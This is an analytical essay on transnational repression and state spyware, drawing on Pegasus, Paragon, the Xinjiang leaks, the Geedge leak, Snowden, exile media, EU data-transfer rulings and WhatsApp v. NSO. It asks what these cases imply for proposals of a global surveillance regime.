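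Transnational repression is spreading to more governments, but the number of incidents is not rising every year. The Jakarta Post's *Transnational repression worsened last year* (2026) reported that six governments joined the list of those engaging in it in 2025. Freedom House's *Mass Incidents Mark Dramatic Year of Transnational Repression* (2025) reported 160 incidents in 2024. These counts leave out online threats and pressure on relatives at home, so they cover only part of what exiles face.

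For a global system, the methods matter more than the totals. Of the 126 incidents in 2025, 49 were detentions and 48 were unlawful deportations. Both normally require help from police or immigration officers in the host country, so about three-quarters of the incidents depended on cooperation between governments. Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China after holding them for over a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said the deportation had spared Thailand "retaliation from China". Kenya admitted helping Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi.

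Interpol gives some idea of how a worldwide watchlist might work. It has 196 member countries and no power to arrest anyone, but it circulates Red Notices, which ask police everywhere to find a wanted person. Its rules presume that a member's request is reasonable. A team of 45 people reviews more than 10,000 notices a year, about one per reviewer per working day, along with other alerts. Leaked documents showed that Interpol approved 90% of Russia's requests even after adding extra checks in response to the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It removed about half of the notices that the people named in them challenged.

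A mistake on a shared list can affect a person for years. Croatia detained the Turkmen activist Aysoltan Niyazova in 2022 because of an Interpol Red Notice, and Polish border guards detained her over the same notice in 2025. She reported in February 2026 that Interpol had cancelled it. But each country decides whether to act on a notice. In March 2025 Kenyan police detained the Sudanese politician Yassir Arman at Sudan's request, then released him a day later when they realised the request was political.

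Spyware lets a government reach exiles without help from the host country. The Congressional Research Service notes that at least 74 countries signed contracts for commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. The software can copy messages, track a phone's location and switch on its microphone. It also endangers the exile's contacts, many of whom still live under the government the exile fled. In 2018, researchers found evidence of spyware on the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada. He had been exchanging private messages with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul that October. Saudi police had also arrested two of Abdulaziz's brothers.

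Exiles who know about these risks may stop calling home or give up politics altogether, and so lose much of the freedom they left the country to gain.

### What partial refuge still achieves

If governments can kidnap their critics abroad, hack their phones and get other countries to send them home, the ability to leave may seem too weak a protection to be worth preserving. In that case, a world regime would take away very little by ending it.

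Many exiles, however, are still much safer abroad. When French police learned in October 2025 of a possible plot to kill the founder of a Russian group that publicises abuses in prisons, they moved him between safe houses until they could arrest the suspects. In 2026 Spain granted asylum to two Salvadoran lawyers for whom Interpol had issued Red Notices at El Salvador's request. American courts sentenced two Russian gangsters to 25 years in prison for an Iranian-backed plot to murder a journalist. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan point out that police protect only a small number of people this closely and most exiles have to pay for their own security.

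All of these people needed help from officials who did not answer to the government pursuing them. If France, Spain and the United States had belonged to a single regime with Russia, El Salvador and Iran, those officials would have had to help the pursuers. There would be no transnational repression because there would be no other country to flee to, and the detentions that Freedom House now records as abuses would be ordinary police work.

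Reaching someone abroad is also expensive. A government has to send agents, buy spyware or offer the host country something for its help, so it tends to concentrate on the critics it cares about most. At home it can watch everyone. A shared system would make watching people anywhere in the world as cheap as watching them at home, and people too obscure to be worth pursuing today would lose their protection.

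Mueller, in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, argues that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under an authoritarian government. Departures can also help a regime by acting as a safety valve, which weakens this argument. But a regime that allows departures for this reason still lets some of its victims go. A world regime would have no foreign country to send them to, so it could only tolerate them, buy them off or punish them.

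### Questions for a proposal

A proposal for a global surveillance system should say whether a person could move somewhere their data would not follow. Such a refuge could still inspect its own laboratories and screen its own DNA orders, while refusing to import a newcomer's file or to hand the person over without a hearing in its own courts. If another country accused the newcomer of planning an attack, the refuge could search their home and workplace while it considered the evidence. A real plotter might gain time this way, so the proposal should say how quickly the search would happen. It should also say who removes a name from the shared watchlist after a court rejects the accusation, and whether people who leave can take their money and family with them.

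A proposal for a global surveillance system should say whether a state could withdraw without becoming an enemy. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and North Korea used that right while pursuing a bomb, so a right to withdraw carries a real risk. But without one, the authority running the system would have no reason to fear losing members, and a whole population could lose its way out at once. A proposal could let a departing state keep its trade as long as inspectors confirmed that it controlled its dangerous laboratories, much as the Montreal Protocol does for non-members that meet its limits. It should also say what happens to the data already collected on that state's residents, because the state would only partly have left if the authority kept those records.

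## Researchers and exile journalists who expose surveillance from abroad

People who cannot leave a country can sometimes still get evidence out of it. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner in the United Arab Emirates, had no passport and was under a travel ban. He received two text messages offering "new secrets" about torture in Emirati prisons if he followed a link. He left the links unopened and forwarded the messages to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital attacks on activists and journalists.

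### How Citizen Lab identified Pegasus

Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) describes what the group did with the messages. Most later spyware investigations use some or all of the same steps:

1. *A target supplies a suspicious message or phone.* Mansoor was wary because attackers had already tried two other companies' spyware on him, in 2011 and 2012.
2. *Researchers look for the software or its traces.* Citizen Lab opened the link on a spare iPhone. After about ten seconds the browser closed, and spyware installed itself through three flaws that Apple had not known about.
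3. *They scan the internet for related servers.* While studying earlier attacks on Emirati dissidents, the group had found a suspicious server, noted how it responded to requests, and searched for others that responded in the same way. It found 237, and Mansoor's links led to one of them.
4. *They work out who made the software and who used it.* The code contained hundreds of references to Pegasus, a product that the Israeli company NSO Group sells only to governments. Old scans connected some of the servers to NSO's own web addresses.

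Citizen Lab had much better evidence of who made the spyware than of who used it. It concluded that the Emirati government was probably the operator because the spyware was expensive, only governments could buy it, and the same government had targeted Mansoor before. It also found links to the same servers in messages to a Mexican journalist, but could not tell how many other people NSO's customers had attacked. It did not publish its full list of web addresses, in case police were using some of them in legitimate investigations.

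After Mansoor forwarded the messages, others did the rest of the work outside the Emirates, where the police watching him could not stop them.

### The Pegasus Project

Examining one phone reveals little about how widely governments use spyware such as NSO's Pegasus. In 2021 Forbidden Stories, a Paris group that continues the work of murdered and threatened journalists, and Amnesty International obtained a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as possible targets. More than 80 journalists from 17 news organisations in 10 countries investigated the list and published their findings that July as the Pegasus Project.

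Amnesty's Security Lab tested 67 phones whose numbers were on the list. It found infections on 23 and signs of attempted infection on another 14. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in some cases because the owner had replaced the phone. Citizen Lab independently reviewed Amnesty's methods and judged them sound.

The 67 phones were about one in 750 of the numbers on the list, and their owners were not a random sample, so nobody can infer from these tests how many of the 50,000 phones had Pegasus on them. NSO denied that the list showed its customers' targets. The journalists never revealed who had leaked the list, which protected the source but left outsiders unable to check where it came from.

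Some of the Pegasus Project's reporters, including journalists in Hungary and India, found their own numbers on the leaked list. They were able to have their phones tested in a laboratory that their governments did not control. If those governments had stopped them from publishing, their partners in Paris, London and Washington could still have published the story.

### Paragon, Serbia and Al Jazeera

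In 2024 a collaborator told Citizen Lab about one web address that turned out to belong to spyware made by Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company that had promised never to sell to authoritarian governments. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) describes how the group searched for servers with similarly unusual security certificates and found apparent customers in Australia, Canada, Cyprus, Denmark, Israel and Singapore. The search missed Italy, which later acknowledged being a customer.

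Citizen Lab gave its results to Meta, which owns WhatsApp. WhatsApp then found and blocked an attack that could infect a phone without its owner doing anything, and in January 2025 it warned roughly 90 people. Several Italians let Citizen Lab examine their phones. It found traces of Paragon's spyware on those of Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, who run an organisation that rescues migrants at sea. It found none on the phone of Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage, but Android phones often overwrite their logs, so he could not be sure his phone was safe.

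Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* identified two more targets, both journalists with iPhones, one of them Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino. Both phones had been in contact with the same attacker's account, which suggests that one Paragon customer was responsible, but Citizen Lab could not identify the customer. In June 2025 an Italian parliamentary committee acknowledged that the government had spied on Casarini and Caccia, but said it could not determine who had targeted Cancellato. Italian prosecutors later confirmed that someone had hacked his phone, according to Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026).

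Exposing the Italian cases required people both inside and outside Italy. Researchers in Toronto and engineers at an American company found the attack, and an Italian committee with access to the intelligence services established who had ordered part of it. Researchers can also be independent of authorities close to home. Citizen Lab, which is based in Ontario, named the provincial police force there as a possible Paragon customer.

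Warnings that Apple sent to iPhone owners revealed the largest known wave of spyware attacks in Serbia. The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, documented 14 targets in 2026, most of them connected with the student protest movement or the opposition. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) confirmed an infection on one student's phone, and its *Targeting Democracy* (2026) later confirmed another on the phone of the University of Belgrade's rector.

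Amnesty found a different program, NoviSpy, on two other devices. One was a student's phone, infected after officers took it during a police interview, which pointed to the Serbian authorities. According to Starks (2026), in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, investigators had no such evidence about who was using Pegasus, and they rarely have any.

Attacks have also become harder for victims to notice. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* (2026) describes spyware that reached devices at the news network Al Jazeera through online adverts. The Israeli company Discover-Tech placed adverts that silently connected selected devices to spyware from another Israeli firm, Candiru. Attackers targeted at least 45 Al Jazeera devices, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Israeli ad-tech firm enables spyware targeting* (2026), though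 not all of them were necessarily infected.

Mansoor received a strange message that he could forward, but an Al Jazeera journalist would have seen an ordinary advert or nothing at all. Detection now depends heavily on companies that can see attacks across millions of devices, such as Apple, Meta and firms that police online advertising. Because most of these companies are American, Serbia's government could not order Apple to keep quiet, but a world authority could.

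### Xinjiang

A system that watches a whole region is harder to study from outside than spyware, because most of its equipment is in government buildings. By 2019, the authorities in Xinjiang, in north-western China, had detained up to a million Uyghurs and other Muslims, according to credible estimates. Police there use a phone app to send information about residents to a central database and receive instructions about whom to investigate.

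Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes how the organisation obtained a copy of the Xinjiang police app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The code showed what officers had to treat as suspicious, including using too much electricity, often avoiding the front door, or having any of 51 network tools such as WhatsApp. Officers also had to investigate people whose relatives had foreign links, so even a phone call to an exile could put a family at risk. In a 2017 directive, the region's Communist Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, demanded surveillance of the region with "no blind spots, no gaps".

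Human Rights Watch learned what officers had to look for. But it had no password for the app and never connected to the live system, so it did not learn how many people the system had flagged or how accurate the system was.

Chinese government documents provided some of the missing information. Procurement notices identified the company that supplied the database, a subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor. Construction tenders described camps with high walls and watchtowers, and researchers abroad used satellite images to check what was built. In 2020 BuzzFeed News reporters noticed that the Chinese mapping service Baidu had blanked out certain places. They compared those places with foreign satellite images and identified more than 260 fortified compounds built since 2017. The images could not show who was inside or why, so the reporters also interviewed former detainees, many of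 whom had reached Kazakhstan.

In 2019 a chain of exiled Uyghurs passed secret Chinese government papers to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). More than 75 journalists in 14 countries worked on the papers, which they called the China Cables. One was a manual for running the camps, which required constant video surveillance and double-locked dormitory doors. Others were bulletins from the database that Human Rights Watch had studied. These bulletins linked the surveillance directly to the camps and recorded that officials had sent 15,683 people to "education and training" in one week of June 2017.

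The Xinjiang Police Files, which news organisations published in May 2022, came from an anonymous hacker who broke into police computers and gave the contents to Adrian Zenz, a German researcher in the United States. Zenz shared them with 14 news organisations. The files included thousands of photographs of people whom police had detained or processed. Guided visits by foreign officials are a poor substitute for such independent evidence. According to ICIJ, one document described how local officers should keep watch during a visit by European diplomats in 2018.

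The Chinese government called both leaks fabrications, so the journalists had to establish that the papers were genuine without access to the offices that had produced them. They used several kinds of check:

- *People who knew the paperwork.* Two people who had previously seen the signature of Zhu Hailun, a senior security official, recognised it on the China Cables, according to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*. Linguists and specialists on Chinese documents examined the wording, and former detainees confirmed much of the content.
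- *Public records.* ChinaFile published Zenz's account of how he checked a speech in the Police Files. A local government website had carried a summary that repeated key phrases. He conceded that open sources could not fully confirm the transcript.
- *Details that would be hard to fake.* Zenz compared the photographs with identity numbers, camera data, satellite images and construction bids, as VOA, an American state broadcaster, reported. Relatives abroad also recognised people in them. DW's *China* quotes Zenz's argument that it is much harder to fake so many images than to fake documents.

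Nearly all these checks depended on people whom the Chinese police could not easily punish for answering. The checks can show that a document is genuine, but not that it is typical. The Police Files come mostly from two areas of Xinjiang and from 2017 and 2018, so they are weaker evidence about the rest of the region and later years.

### The Geedge leak

Chinese companies also export surveillance and censorship technology. One is Geedge Networks, whose chief scientist, Fang Binxing, helped create the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. In September 2025, a hacktivist group posted online about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and a related state laboratory. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, the files showed that Geedge had supplied governments in Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan and at least one country that has not been identified.

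Journalists and human rights groups, including Amnesty International and Justice For Myanmar, had already spent most of a year studying over 100,000 documents from the leak, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025). People in Myanmar could tell that websites had stopped working, but they learned whose equipment was responsible only because documents leaked from China and analysts in other countries studied them.

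University researchers then built a working copy of the company's main firewall from its leaked source code, which is seldom possible with a secret surveillance product. Their paper, *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026), describes small quirks in how the firewall handles internet traffic that allow outsiders to recognise it in use.

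The leak also exposed a weakness in earlier outside research. Researchers usually measure censorship by testing websites from standard lists. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) compared the two most widely used lists with web addresses from the leaked files and found that 93.7% of the censored addresses were on neither list. Outside researchers had therefore missed most of these blocked sites for years.

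### The Snowden disclosures

Democracies conceal surveillance programmes too. In May 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), flew from Hawaii to Hong Kong with a large collection of secret files. He gave copies to journalists who worked with *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post*. The first story revealed that a secret court had ordered the phone company Verizon to give the NSA records of its customers' calls. The American government soon acknowledged the programme, which confirmed that the court order was genuine.

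Many of the files Edward Snowden leaked came from Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, so British officials threatened *The Guardian* with legal action unless it handed over or destroyed its copy. On 20 July 2013 the newspaper's staff used drills and angle grinders to destroy the hard drives in the basement of its London office while two GCHQ technicians watched. The editor, Alan Rusbridger, had already told officials that this would not stop the reporting, because there were other copies in the United States and Brazil.

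*The Guardian* continued its work from New York. American law makes it very difficult for a government to stop a newspaper from publishing, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block publication of secret papers on the Vietnam War. Britain gives newspapers much less protection. This legal difference between two close allies was enough for the reporting to continue, even though their intelligence agencies were partners in the programmes it revealed.

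Snowden himself needed a government that would refuse an American request to send him home. The United States cancelled his passport, and he got stuck at a Moscow airport on his way from Hong Kong. Venezuela, Nicaragua and Bolivia offered him asylum, but he had no safe way to reach them. Russia then gave him temporary asylum, though it had its own reasons and did little to defend privacy.

### Exile media and their funding

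Exposing surveillance achieves more if the people being watched hear about it. Exile outlets gather information from inside a country and report it to readers there.

The Russian news site Meduza has worked from Latvia since 2014. Journalists and readers inside Russia send it information, although the Russian government has declared it "undesirable" and can prosecute people who help it or give it money. The authorities blocked its website in 2022, so it reaches readers through newsletters, social media and an app designed to get round the block. Its staff can still be surveilled abroad. In 2023 Citizen Lab and the digital rights group Access Now found that someone had used Pegasus spyware on the phone of Meduza's publisher, Galina Timchenko, while she was in Berlin. They could not establish which government had done it.

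Radio Free Asia (RFA) began broadcasting in 1996 with money from the US Congress. It was among the first to report the mass detentions in Xinjiang in 2017. Reporters in its Uyghur service in Washington telephoned police stations and village offices in the region, and some officials told them how many local people were in the camps. Chinese authorities detained relatives of several of its reporters.

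The US government cut funding to both outlets in 2025. Meduza lost about 15% of its budget when President Trump froze foreign aid in January, and had to lay off staff. RFA depended almost entirely on a grant that the administration tried to end in March. By May it was laying off about 90% of its US staff and closing its Uyghur service, the only independent news service in that language. It stopped producing news at the end of October. Congress later approved new money, and RFA resumed some broadcasts to China in early 2026, on a much smaller scale.

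Radio Free Asia was beyond Beijing's control but depended on funding from Washington. Meduza kept operating because no single funder could close it. An outlet covering a global surveillance system would likewise need several sources of money, none of them controlled by the system's operators.

### What happened after the exposures

| Exposure | Action that followed | What continued |
|---|---|---|
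| Mansoor's messages (2016) | Apple repaired the three flaws about ten days after Citizen Lab's first report | The Emirates arrested Mansoor in 2017 and kept him in prison; NSO went on selling Pegasus |
| Pegasus Project (2021) | The United States put NSO and Candiru on a trade blacklist | Both companies' spyware was still in use in 2025 |
| Phone hacking in Greece (2022) | The intelligence chief and a top aide to the prime minister resigned | The prime minister won re-election in 2023 |
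| Paragon's Italian customers (2025) | Parliament and prosecutors investigated, and Italy's contracts with Paragon ended | Prosecutors took over a year to confirm that someone had hacked Cancellato |
| Xinjiang leaks and research (from 2018) | The United States, the EU and others sanctioned officials; Congress banned most imports from the region | The Chinese government kept its security system in Xinjiang |
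| Snowden's files (2013) | In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records | In 2016 Britain passed a law that expressly authorised bulk surveillance |

Technical repairs are the most dependable result. Apple's 2016 update protected anyone who installed it, not just Mansoor. Repairs also make the next attack more expensive, although spyware companies keep finding new flaws.

Exposing surveillance has led to the removal of officials mainly in countries where voters, opposition parties and courts could act on the findings. Greece is the best example. A court there has also sentenced Sara Hamou, who managed the companies behind the spyware, to eight years in prison, though Citizen Lab notes that the sentence is subject to appeal. No comparable process followed in the Emirates or China.

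Sanctions have had mixed results. Candiru had been on the American blacklist since 2021 (Smalley, 2026, *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*), but that did not stop the attacks on Al Jazeera. A government that loses one supplier may simply turn to another. Lantern reports that when the Western company Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023, Geedge took over the country's internet filtering and reused some of Sandvine's equipment. The sanctions over Xinjiang also came during a wider dispute between the United States and China, so the evidence alone may not have produced them.

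The UN, the nearest thing to a world authority, gave the weakest response. In August 2022 its human rights office found that China's actions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. In October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating the finding. National governments and companies could still act without the council's permission, which they could not do under a single global regime.

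These cases exclude any spying that governments decided against for fear of exposure. Even so, publicity seems to do much more to warn other potential victims than to rescue the people whose surveillance it exposes.

### Whether insiders could expose a world system

Leaks by a global surveillance system's own staff might partly replace exposure by foreign critics. If the system employed ten million people and one in a million tried to leak something each year, there would be about ten attempts a year. But if AI software did most of the watching, as in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, the system could have far fewer human staff who might object.

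Insiders willing to leak have not been scarce so far, however. In 2019, a member of China's political establishment leaked another set of papers about Xinjiang to *The New York Times*. The papers showed that the government had purged officials who did not support the detentions strongly enough, according to Amnesty International's *Leaked Chinese government documents*. The leaker took a serious risk, but the newspaper could publish the papers with very little.

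An insider needs a safe place, a publisher that the authorities cannot stop, and independent experts who can check the evidence. All three would be hard to provide under a single regime.

Edward Snowden found refuge in Russia, but a world regime would leave no foreign country to flee to. It could set aside premises that its police may not enter, such as the offices of an independent inspectorate, but this protection would last only as long as the regime respected it. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, lived in Ecuador's embassy in London for almost seven years, and British police arrested him as soon as Ecuador withdrew its protection. The premises would also need guards, supplies and money that the central authority could not cut off.

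Having outlets in several countries helps a story get published because a government that wants to suppress it usually has to stop all of them. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of suppressing a leak at home, and journalists in 14 countries have copies, as with the China Cables. If the governments' attempts are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%, so the story has a 77% chance of appearing somewhere. If one authority decides for all 14 countries, that chance falls to 10%. The true advantage is smaller because real governments put pressure on one another, but *The Guardian* needed only one country where it could continue.

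Encryption protects a leaked file on its way to a journalist, but it would not hide the insider, because Bostrom's freedom tags would record the insider's hands and surroundings before the file was sent. To make such leaks possible, the regime would have to let some people communicate unobserved, and a plotter might then try to pass as one of them.

Citizen Lab could investigate Pegasus because it had its own phones, could scan the internet freely and did not need NSO's permission. Independent experts checking a world system would need similar freedom to take apart its devices, read its software and compare its records with what had happened. They would also need companies like Apple to be free to warn customers about the authority's spying.

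A regime could write all three protections into its founding rules, but they would work only if judges, police and funders in some places could refuse orders from the centre.

A monitoring system would also have some secrets worth keeping. If someone leaked the exact rules for spotting a person growing a pathogen, plotters could learn to avoid detection. Citizen Lab faced a smaller version of this conflict when it withheld web addresses that police might be using. A proposal for worldwide monitoring could similarly let outside experts publish evidence of abuse while withholding details of detection methods. Someone other than the system's operators should decide what to withhold, because the operators could use secrecy as an excuse to suppress any embarrassing story.

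## Courts and regulators that constrain another state's surveillance

Researchers abroad can show that a government has spied on somebody, but neither they nor a foreign court can simply make it stop. Judges in Luxembourg, for example, have no authority over the NSA and no police to enforce their orders in the United States. Most countries also recognise *state immunity*, a rule that generally prevents their courts from trying another government for its official acts.

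A court has power over data, property and companies on its own territory, so it can constrain foreign surveillance only when the state or company involved has something to lose there. It can forbid companies from sending personal data to a country whose spy agencies would read it. It can let a victim collect damages from property the foreign government owns locally. It can also give orders to a spyware maker that needs local customers, investors or computers, even if the maker's customers are governments the court cannot command.

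### The European Union and American surveillance

American companies have a lot to lose in Europe. EU law generally forbids sending personal data abroad unless it will be protected there. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can declare a country's protection "adequate", which lets companies send data there freely. In 2000 it did this for American companies that promised to follow a set of privacy principles called Safe Harbour.

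In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, Austrian law student Max Schrems complained to the Irish data regulator that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could obtain it. The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which in October 2015 struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement that allowed such transfers. The ruling, known as *Schrems I*, requires a foreign country's data protection to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The court objected to laws that give authorities general access to the content of people's communications, and to the lack of any legal way for Europeans to see, correct or delete what American agencies held on them.

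The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016, after the United States added an ombudsperson in the State Department to handle European complaints. The court struck this down too, in *Schrems II* in July 2020. It examined two legal bases for American surveillance, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333. Section 702 lets the NSA obtain foreigners' communications from American companies, and a secret court approves the general procedures once a year but not each target. The executive order covers collection outside the United States. The court found that neither limited surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not enforce their rights in American courts. The ombudsperson did not make up for this, because she belonged to the executive and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

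In October 2022 President Biden signed an order meant to answer both objections. It allows American agencies to collect communications only where this is necessary and proportionate to one of a list of objectives, and it applies to people of any nationality. It also created a way to complain:

1. A European complains to their national data regulator, which passes the complaint to the United States.
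2. A civil liberties officer in the office of the Director of National Intelligence investigates.
3. If the person is dissatisfied, three judges of a new Data Protection Review Court examine the case, and a lawyer with security clearance argues the complainant's side.
4. The judges can order the agencies to delete data or change what they do. The complainant gets a standard reply that does not reveal whether any surveillance took place.

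The attorney general appoints the judges from outside the government and can dismiss them only for serious reasons such as misconduct. The Commission accepted these changes in July 2023 and approved a third deal, the Data Privacy Framework.

After foreign protests over Snowden's disclosures, President Obama extended some privacy safeguards to foreigners in January 2014, but Europeans still could not take a complaint to judges. The United States allowed this only after a foreign court threatened its companies' business. The 2022 changes had limits. In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 and widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by noyb, the privacy group Schrems founded, points out that the review court is part of the Justice Department and owes its independence to an order that any president can change.

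### The Latombe case and the American privacy board

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the new deal. Allioui (2025) explains in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework* that Latombe also sits on the board of France's data regulator but sued in a personal capacity. The General Court ruled against him in September 2025, finding the review court independent enough. It also held that agencies did not need an independent body's permission before collecting data in bulk, as long as judges could review the collection afterwards.

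Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), he argues that:

- the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent;
- a proper tribunal needs a basis in law, and an executive order may not be enough;
- bulk collection should require independent permission in advance;
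- the president should not have the power to update the list of permitted objectives in secret.

The appeal was still undecided on 19 November 2026, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. Schrems was preparing a new challenge but had not yet filed it. The Court of Justice has struck down both deals it has examined, though the 2022 changes address its earlier objections more directly than the ombudsperson did.

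The General Court judged American law as it stood in July 2023, so it did not have to consider President Trump's firing of the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. The five-member board reviews American counterterrorism programmes. The attorney general is supposed to consult it when choosing the review court's judges, and the board is asked under the 2022 order to check every year whether the complaints system works. Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* records that one member remained after the firings, too few for the board to take formal decisions.

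Two of the three members removed from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board sued, and a judge ruled in May 2025 that their removal was unlawful. Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* reports that the appeals court suspended that ruling weeks later, reasoning that the president can normally fire such officials at will. The case then waited for the Supreme Court, which decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The board members' case still appeared to be open in mid-November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the appeals court to protect them.

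EU data regulators asked the Commission in July 2026 to review the deal. According to Duball, a Commission official told a conference in November that the assessment was continuing but that *Slaughter* mainly concerned the deal's commercial side, not government access to data. That argument does not cover the privacy board, which is supposed to watch the spy agencies. If a president can empty the board that checks the complaints system, the independence of the system's judges depends largely on the president's restraint.

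Duball notes that more than 3,700 organisations now use the deal. This gives the United States a reason to satisfy European judges, but it also makes the Commission reluctant to withdraw its approval. In May 2023, for example, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending European users' data to the United States. The Commission approved the new deal before the deadline, so Meta never had to stop.

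European regulators can use the same powers against authoritarian states. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million because staff in China could view European users' data and the company had not shown that Chinese law adequately protected that data. TikTok appealed. Such a fine can keep some Europeans' data away from Chinese agencies, but it does not protect people in China.

### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

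Courts can also act against the companies that supply foreign governments. In October 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO Group, the maker of the Pegasus spyware, in California. NSO had used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices that May. WhatsApp accused it of breaking American and Californian computer-crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service.

NSO argued that it had acted for foreign governments and should share their immunity. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2021, holding that the American immunity law protects states and their agencies but not private contractors. In January 2023, the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal. If NSO had won, any government could have protected its hackers from American lawsuits by hiring them from a private company.

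In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable. NSO's connection to California was strong enough for the court to hear the case because its system had sent messages through WhatsApp's servers there 43 times in May 2019, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026). In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. Hamilton later cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, so NSO owed about $4.4 million in total.

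The jury awarded about $120,000 for each targeted device, but the final award was about $3,200 per device. According to evidence at the trial, NSO's standard price for a European government was $7 million for the ability to watch 15 phones at a time. One contract at that price would cover the final award, so the damages give NSO little reason to change its business.

The injunction Hamilton issued in October 2025 was more serious for NSO. It forbids the company to develop, use or sell technology that interacts with WhatsApp, or to open accounts there without permission, and orders it to destroy the code it already has. BHRRC, which tracks companies' human rights records, reports that NSO had told the court such an order could "force NSO out of business". NSO also argued that the order would keep the US government from using its products. The company had just gained American investors and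 appointed a former American envoy to Israel as its chairman, according to the news site CyberScoop. These connections may bring it political support in Washington, but they also make American court orders harder to ignore.

In December 2025, Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction. NSO has appealed the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Press freedom and digital rights groups supported WhatsApp in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

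Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp accused NSO of attacking its users again and asked Hamilton to hold it in contempt of court. WhatsApp relied on one Meta investigator, who linked 23 new accounts to NSO but did not fully explain how. Hamilton refused in October, writing that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the order. WhatsApp feared that revealing its methods would help spyware makers avoid detection. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, notes that Apple dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Judges can examine secret evidence privately or appoint an expert to do so, and an injunction against spyware is hard to enforce without an arrangement like this.

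WhatsApp, an American company, has won an injunction over NSO's misuse of its servers, but the people whose phones NSO's customers searched have not yet had a trial in American courts. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO in 2022 after at least 226 Pegasus infections of its employees' phones. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 as a mostly foreign dispute. An appeals court revived it, but the judge dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The journalists plan to appeal.

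### Suing the government that did the spying

A victim who sues the foreign state itself faces state immunity. US and English courts have read similar exceptions to that immunity in opposite ways.

In the American case, *Kidane v. Ethiopia*, an Ethiopian-born US citizen living in Maryland sued under a pseudonym. He alleged that Ethiopian agents had infected his home computer in 2012 with FinSpy, a program that recorded his internet calls and his family's online activity for months. American law lets people sue a foreign state for some kinds of harm that occur in the United States, but a federal appeals court held in 2017 that the whole wrongful act must take place there. Ethiopia had planned the attack and sent the program from abroad, so it kept its immunity and the court dismissed the case. Under that reading, a government is safest from a lawsuit when its agents stay in their own country,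 as they do in most hacking.

Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in London, sued Saudi Arabia in England after an attacker put Pegasus spyware on his two iPhones in 2018. British law on state immunity has an exception for personal injury caused by an act in the United Kingdom, and he had suffered psychiatric harm. Saudi Arabia argued that the exception did not apply because much of the conduct took place abroad. In 2022 the High Court held that only some of the acts that caused the injury had to take place in Britain. Saudi Arabia's appeal ended after it failed to provide the court-ordered security for costs.

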